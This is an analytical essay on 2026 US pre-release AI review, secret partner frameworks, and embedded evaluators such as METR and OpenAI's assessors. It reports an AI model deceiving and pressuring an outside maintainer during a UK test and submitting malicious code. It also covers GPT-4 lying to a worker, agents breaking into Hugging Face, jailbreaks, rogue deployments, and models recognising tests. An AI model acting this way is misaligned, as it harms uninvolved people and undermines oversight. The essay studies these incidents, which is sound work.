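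Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found that Fable posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He also thought the action would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

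On the public evidence, the critics have the better argument. The government may have had classified information that would change this conclusion, but it published none. Fable's return less than three weeks later doesn't settle the question. Anthropic had added new safeguards by then, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company said that CAISI's researchers had called them "extraordinarily strong". The government may have forced a useful fix, or it may have been looking for a way to back down.

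The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also awkward for the government. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in that model and could not verify the fix, and OpenAI still released it. In June, US officials effectively recalled Fable over what Anthropic understood to be a narrow jailbreak. Fable's underlying model was more capable, so a stricter standard could make sense, but nobody had announced one. The US government and the UK institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Testers across all the teams involved had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. A developer could go through this testing and still not know what would satisfy the government.

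Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wanted Congress to create a transparent, fair process for this, based on technical facts. It also argued that no company can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

### OpenAI's objection to a permanent system

OpenAI cooperated with the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It accepted a limited release as the quickest route to a general one while officials worked out a repeatable process for companies.

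This is partly a commercial argument, since OpenAI earns more from a general launch. But the point about security teams is sound, and comparing the delay with defenders' head start over attackers gives an estimate of the harm. Suppose the government uses its full 30 days, and the partners then have the model to themselves for 12 days, the time between the GPT-5.6 preview and the reported clearance. A defender outside the group waits 42 days. If attackers get a comparable model six months after the developer finishes its own, that defender has lost almost a quarter of the head start.

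The harm from releasing a model without delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often a review would catch something serious. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for hacking. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced some components of an attack, but not a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. It used the preview to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. The preview's roughly 20 selected customers could help show whether the safeguards interfered with their work, but they had little reason to attempt the kind of misuse the safeguards were meant to stop.

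### A licence in practice?

Two think tanks with very different politics concluded that the June events amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary order had produced involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued in more detail that no single action had created a licensing system, but that the export controls had shown every developer what might happen if it refused a request. OpenAI received such a request within two weeks and complied.

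No one can know whether OpenAI would have agreed without Anthropic's example. OpenAI had staged releases for its own reasons since GPT-2. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, so the preview was not its first choice.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people who said the government now decided which companies could use the newest models. The administration disputes this description, and a White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because choosing who gets a model early is a different power from deciding whether a company may sell it. The difference matters less to a company that is waiting for permission to expand its list of early users.

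The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It objected to a president doing so in secret, without courts or Congress being able to check the decision. It suggested that officials could give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other, though it had no evidence that anything like this had happened. The worry about unequal treatment was not far-fetched, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

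### Who becomes a trusted partner

Officials finished the framework in early August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices would take part in the 30-day review. During that time, the model would sit in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did.

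The framework excludes open models. This leaves a large gap, because a check before release is most valuable for a model that its developer can't recall. But a voluntary American review would do nothing about the strongest open models, which are Chinese, and might only slow down their American competitors.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This avoids testing a weaker early copy, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious fault without delaying the launch.

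The published order gives only a general purpose for choosing partners: to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That suggests a broader group of partners than the large companies that dominated the first round of Project Glasswing, but it doesn't entitle any hospital or bank to be chosen.

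| | What the order and later reports establish | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects partners | Developers and the government together, under the order; the administration, according to CNBC's sources | Which official has the final say, and what happens if a developer disagrees |
| Criteria | Secure innovation and protection of critical infrastructure | What an organisation must prove, and whether it can apply or appeal |
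| Models covered | Closed models with advanced capabilities and national security risks | The threshold, which depends on a classified test |
| Foreign partners | The order does not exclude them | Whether foreign governments qualify |
| Outside evaluators | The order does not mention them | Whether a developer needs the government's agreement to let them in |

The last row matters most for safety research. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release under its own agreement with OpenAI. If officials treated an evaluator like METR as another trusted partner, they could influence who studies a model as well as who profits from it. The order doesn't require this, but it doesn't prevent it either. It allows the government to share its own assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

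Companies wanted to join but didn't know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Smaller AI companies complained that much of the industry, like the public, didn't know the list of partners or the thresholds, according to Fortune (2026). A developer outside the August meetings therefore couldn't tell whether its next model would meet the thresholds.

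In September, a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favoured the big companies that had already read the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quoted one person who summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The White House responded only that it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

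The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent, but reporting by Axios, Fortune and CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) supports the basic point about secrecy.

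Officials are justified in keeping the questions in their hacking test secret, because developers could train models to fail them and attackers might learn something useful. But the government could publish a general rule without publishing the test. Tech Policy Press proposed a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Officials could also publish the criteria for partners, as Anthropic did in October for its three tiers of cyber access. There seems to be little reason for security teams to know less about the government's criteria than about a private company's.

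The government helps review applicants for the highest of those tiers, so its influence over early access no longer depends entirely on the unpublished framework. An organisation can meet Anthropic's published requirements for that tier and still have to satisfy officials whose criteria it can't read.

### The UK institute's July test

Foreign access was sensitive even before the June directive. In April, Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States felt at a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also had privileged access to Mythos 5, and one of its tests went wrong in July.

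The institute was testing what Mythos 5 could do in a cyberattack. It had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

Evaluators often test models with safeguards off, and they connect them to the internet because real attacks use it, so neither test condition was careless in itself. But they also removed two of the barriers between the model and people outside the test, including the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a tester can protect the developer's secrets, but it does not protect outsiders whose projects become targets.

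The institute then replayed the scenario, this time telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had attacked because it thought the project was part of an exercise, it should now have attacked less often, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. An evaluator who had only asked questions could easily have concluded that the model would behave well.

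Anthropic also examined the case, and in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description places fault in the model as well as in the test setup, which seems right. Turning off cyber safeguards explains why the model was willing to write an exploit, but not why it deceived a stranger.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement could come from the models recognising the test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI had found when they trained o3 against covert actions. The institute could see this only because its access let it repeat the scenario under different conditions.

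Earlier tests had also affected people who knew nothing about them. GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, and agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face. Testers can reduce the danger by giving a model a closed network with imitation websites and projects, but the model may then more easily recognise that it is being tested. They can also keep the real internet and have a person approve each message or piece of code before it leaves the test. That would make a long test much slower, but for a model with its cyber safeguards off, the delay seems justified to protect people who never agreed to take part.

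## METR inside the developers: the four-company pilot and Anthropic

The UK institute was testing a single model, which is how most outside evaluators have worked. In 2026, METR also began to assess whole companies, including how their staff used unreleased models.

### Why assess a company

A test timed for launch can come too late, because staff may use a model for months before customers do. Inside the company, the model may also have access to things a customer's copy can't reach, such as the company's own code and the training of the next model. The danger depends on the model, what the company lets it do, and how closely anyone watches it. If the company never releases the model, a test timed for launch never happens. A January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

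METR moved towards company-level assessment gradually. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees for the review. The following month, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each developer "as an entity" for the risk of losing control of its AI, and to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. After someone at Anthropic proposed the exercise, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

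### The pilot of February and March 2026

The first industry-wide assessment covered the month from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose.

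METR concentrated on the danger of what it called a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company could probably have shut it down with strong measures. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

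A test of the model alone could not have supported this conclusion. Such a test can show what an agent is able to do, and sometimes what it is inclined to do, but the agent's opportunity to act depends on how the company monitors its agents and what permissions it gives them.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, although it had to accept OpenAI's approval again when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without the public being told, provided it had not yet approved information for the report.

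The right to leave silently could bias the results. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after seeing its private report. METR's account of the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it was. There is no evidence this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

METR acknowledged these limits, writing that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation" in a comment below METR's summary.

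### The case for working inside

Apollo Research and GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI, argued for placing evaluators inside the companies. One reason is that models can recognise tests, which had made Apollo Research's results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026) concluded that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

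Another argument for outside review is that a developer may have good grounds for a safety claim but be unable to publish them without revealing how it trains its models. Apollo Research proposes that an independent group review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. It also argues that such groups can build expertise that developers lack. Developers understand their own training runs best, but finding out how a model comes to scheme takes other skills, which don't help a company sell its products. A specialist group could develop these skills once and use them at several companies, if outside reviews become normal.

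GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September 2026, argues that evaluators with employee-like access can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems, and can do so under stronger security. Charnock and Casper, who helped to devise the three access levels, are among its authors. Embedded evaluators see more secrets, but they work on the developer's laptop in the developer's office, so they have no need to take copies away. In two security incidents earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that stored several developers' secrets on its own machines would be an attractive target.

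GovAI examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that developers start hosting evaluators now, and that the evaluators cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and how well aligned its models are. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating problems. The pilot covered a single month and fell well short of these recommendations.

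Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, disagreed with part of this case. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thought outside evaluators should instead act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

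Cotra expects three benefits from this openness. Companies could learn safety methods from one another, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate on equal terms. And other people could judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

That last point is a problem for Apollo Research's proposal, because if an evaluator reports only a conclusion, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This may be enough for a narrow factual question, such as whether a company trained a model on its chain of thought. It works less well where experts could disagree about the same data.

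### Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable group. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported the idea, the Associated Press reported (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

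Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits the daily work well, because a resident examiner sees records as they arise, gets to know the staff, and learns which questions to ask. It fits the balance of power much less well. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't make them leave, whereas METR is a nonprofit whose access depends on Anthropic's consent.

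Bank examiners in the United States also generally keep their reports on individual banks confidential, but the regulator can act on what they find. METR has no such power, and its influence depends mainly on what it publishes, so redactions weaken it much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That description would cover anything from a week's access to a finished model to working in the company's offices.

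On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes their access to internal tools as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

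Anthropic said it could not show the public everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It wants evaluators to see this material and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It said evaluators need expertise in testing leading models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

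Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is difficult to repeat, because anyone repeating a study of a company's private records would need the same access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had been working inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei made his pledge. It published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

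GovAI's seven questions also work as a guide to the terms. Several details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment.

| Design question | What it settles | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators examine | Whether progress had sped up, and how much of this was due to AI |
| Information gathering | What they can see and whom they can ask | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
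| Duration | How long they stay | 12 August to 29 October |
| Timing | Which stage or period they cover | The company's progress up to October 2026, including unreleased models |
| Terms of engagement | Who pays and who controls the work | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models; METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Disclosure | What they can publish | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
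| Escalation | What they can do about a serious problem | METR could criticise Anthropic in public but could not order changes |

METR's staff time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR received measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. It called its access to internal data "unprecedented".

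*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores for these models, so a mistake in the company's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate.

Even so, the scores provided evidence about the pace of progress that the public record did not. METR learned the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

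### Around twice as fast

METR's main conclusion was that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that software or a language model can grade. Most of the METR team agreed with this estimate, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range was a loose judgement that also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, although Mowshowitz treats it as a confidence interval.

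Anthropic combines results from many benchmarks into a single score using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by the research group Epoch AI. In its benchmark analysis, METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

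That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A single index also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose one model raises the score on a test from 40% to 60%, and the next raises it to 80%. The second improvement is bigger if the remaining questions were much harder, but the percentages alone don't show whether they were. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling.

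METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how fast it was improving. In the example above, a rise of 19 points a year would be only 1.4 times the earlier rate if that rate had really been 13.6 points instead of 10. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

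METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

That guess could mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's extra help. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7.

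Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number for their own work. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower estimate. Suppose half the time needed for a research result is people's own work and the other half is waiting for a training run. If AI makes people 12 times faster and leaves the waiting time unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

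1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

People may also use the saved time to try ideas they would once have skipped. One researcher told METR that some experiments had not seemed worth trying when each took a day or two to set up. Many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. METR also found no bottleneck holding back progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power. This may be its most worrying finding, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks.

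The result seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result, though it doesn't make the data more precise.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic had given its own account in August, in a risk report covering February to July. The public version ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's statement that AI was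 making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

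Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two may have been literally true, but it left out the fact readers most needed, which was how close the factor was to two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Someone who read only the statement could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it, while METR's figure for October compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. The figure therefore does not by itself prove the statement wrong. On the simple calculation above, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.7, or somewhat more if AI was already helping before October 2025. Comparing the public report with the private one supports a stronger criticism, and METR concluded from its wider evidence that the public report "overall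 understates" the acceleration.

That difference could affect how Anthropic manages risk, because an early warning threshold is less useful if a company describes an estimate near it as safely below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

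METR had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report in May. As in the next review, METR (2026) accepted the company's risk rating, which was "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

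### Most of the key evidence redacted

METR could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions, as METR disclosed at the top of the assessment. METR also listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

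The public argument rests largely on the benchmark scores, which are consistent with an acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Private evidence helped METR settle on about two, and METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic had removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. A trusted evaluator could have confirmed a single clear measurement, so redacting it would have lost little. But when the people who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, other experts' readings would be especially valuable. Cotra had made the general case for publishing such evidence six weeks earlier.

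Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

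That reason is serious, because a competitor that learned which parts of Anthropic's research had sped up most would know where to invest. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing the details could increase the danger. But a company that wanted only to protect its commercial lead would redact much the same material, so outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell how many of the redactions the safety argument justifies.

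A second evaluator could help without revealing the secrets to competitors. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has accelerated substantially, and that METR would report an acceleration 90% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it hadn't. A report of acceleration from METR should then raise the reader's confidence to 75%. If another team with the same error rates independently reached the same conclusion, confidence would rise to 90%. The real gain would be smaller, because the same misleading data could fool both teams. The second team might also disagree, in which case the public would learn that the evidence was weaker than it seemed.

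Another proposal, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper and supported by Mowshowitz, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. This would show the evidence to people with legal authority over the company, but would not necessarily let outside scientists examine it.

Anthropic had described the redactions it could require under its October arrangement as narrow. In the November assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information. Even a rule that allowed it to redact only commercially sensitive details might not have helped much, because the measurements that best show how fast a company's research is moving are also the ones its competitors would most like to see.

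### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges published an objection to the arrangement in September, a few days after Amodei's pledge and well before the assessment came out, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy to remove to be a meaningful check on the company.

METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. It applied this policy at Anthropic, where one member of its team had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

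Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust the result, but it doesn't make an evaluator independent. A stricter rule would bar anyone who had recently discussed a job with the company. That would shrink an already small pool of people who know how to do this work, which may be why METR chose review by a colleague instead.

The financial objection is weaker. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free tokens from the companies, and Gyges points out that these are worth a lot of money. Tokens that METR uses to examine a company's models or data are a reasonable cost of the evaluation. Tokens for its other research are closer to a gift, although METR could presumably now afford to buy many of them.

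Gyges also traces METR's funding through other organisations. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof. These links are a reason for METR to publish clear accounts of its funding, but they are only weak evidence that Anthropic's investors influence its findings.

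Staffing is a more practical problem. Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and sending six to each of the four companies in the pilot would take 24 of them. Two and a half people were enough to investigate one question and challenge Anthropic's public account, but the continuous supervision that GovAI recommends would take far more.

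The power to revoke access seems the strongest objection, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public about this but could not insist on an answer. A bank that ended an examiner's inquiry this way would be in trouble with its regulator. METR has also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

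METR's conduct since September is still evidence against the claim that it would be of no use. It said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, that most of the key evidence was missing, and that the company had dropped a planned check. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about at least some of this.

But the assessment could have faced a harder test of its independence. Amodei had already written that AI was helping to build its successors, so the main finding supported his argument. A finding of rapid progress is also not obviously bad news for a company preparing to go public. A conclusion that threatened a major launch would show more about how Anthropic treats an unwelcome evaluator and how METR responds to pressure.

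Anthropic has other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October. Accenture could supply many more people than METR, which would help with the staffing problem. But a consultancy earns some of its money by helping businesses adopt new technology, potentially including Anthropic's. This would make it harder to judge whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially than whether a nonprofit that refuses payment does. Outsiders would need to know who pays for the evaluations and how much other business the two companies do together.

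## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman supported Amodei's idea and pledged on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pledge came after details of the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the AI field. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls embedded assessors. The agreements let the assessors see material that outsiders have rarely seen, but give them much less access than Altman had promised.

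On 22 September, OpenAI had described what it wanted from assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The document relies on two terms, which Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. It also has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

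OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. For example, if a safety case for letting staff use a new model claims that software checks every command the model runs, an assessor could look for gaps in the logs. OpenAI also wanted assessors to attack its safeguards against jailbreaks and against misuse for hacking or biological weapons. In return, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

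### What each assessor will study

The four organisations have different jobs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them at length, and Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own accounts.

| Assessor | Question | Time and staff | Materials | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; test results; monitoring systems and what they flagged | The public, through two reports |
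| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Interpretability researchers, with Goodfire's own software | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | First phase limited to one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI and the public |
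| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, old transcripts, safety case documents | The public, and a board committee |

Apollo Research's pilot is large for this kind of work. If all six people work full-time, it will take about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times as many as METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic.

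OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR will decide what to look for and can design its own experiments. That freedom matters because a developer bases its tests on its own guesses about what could go wrong. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

Goodfire differs from the other three assessors. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a specialist who helps a company debug its models does a different job from one who tells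 the public whether they are safe, even if OpenAI calls both assessors.

Even so, the technical access is remarkable. Goodfire will use white-box methods during training, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed model.

### Apollo Research's four claims

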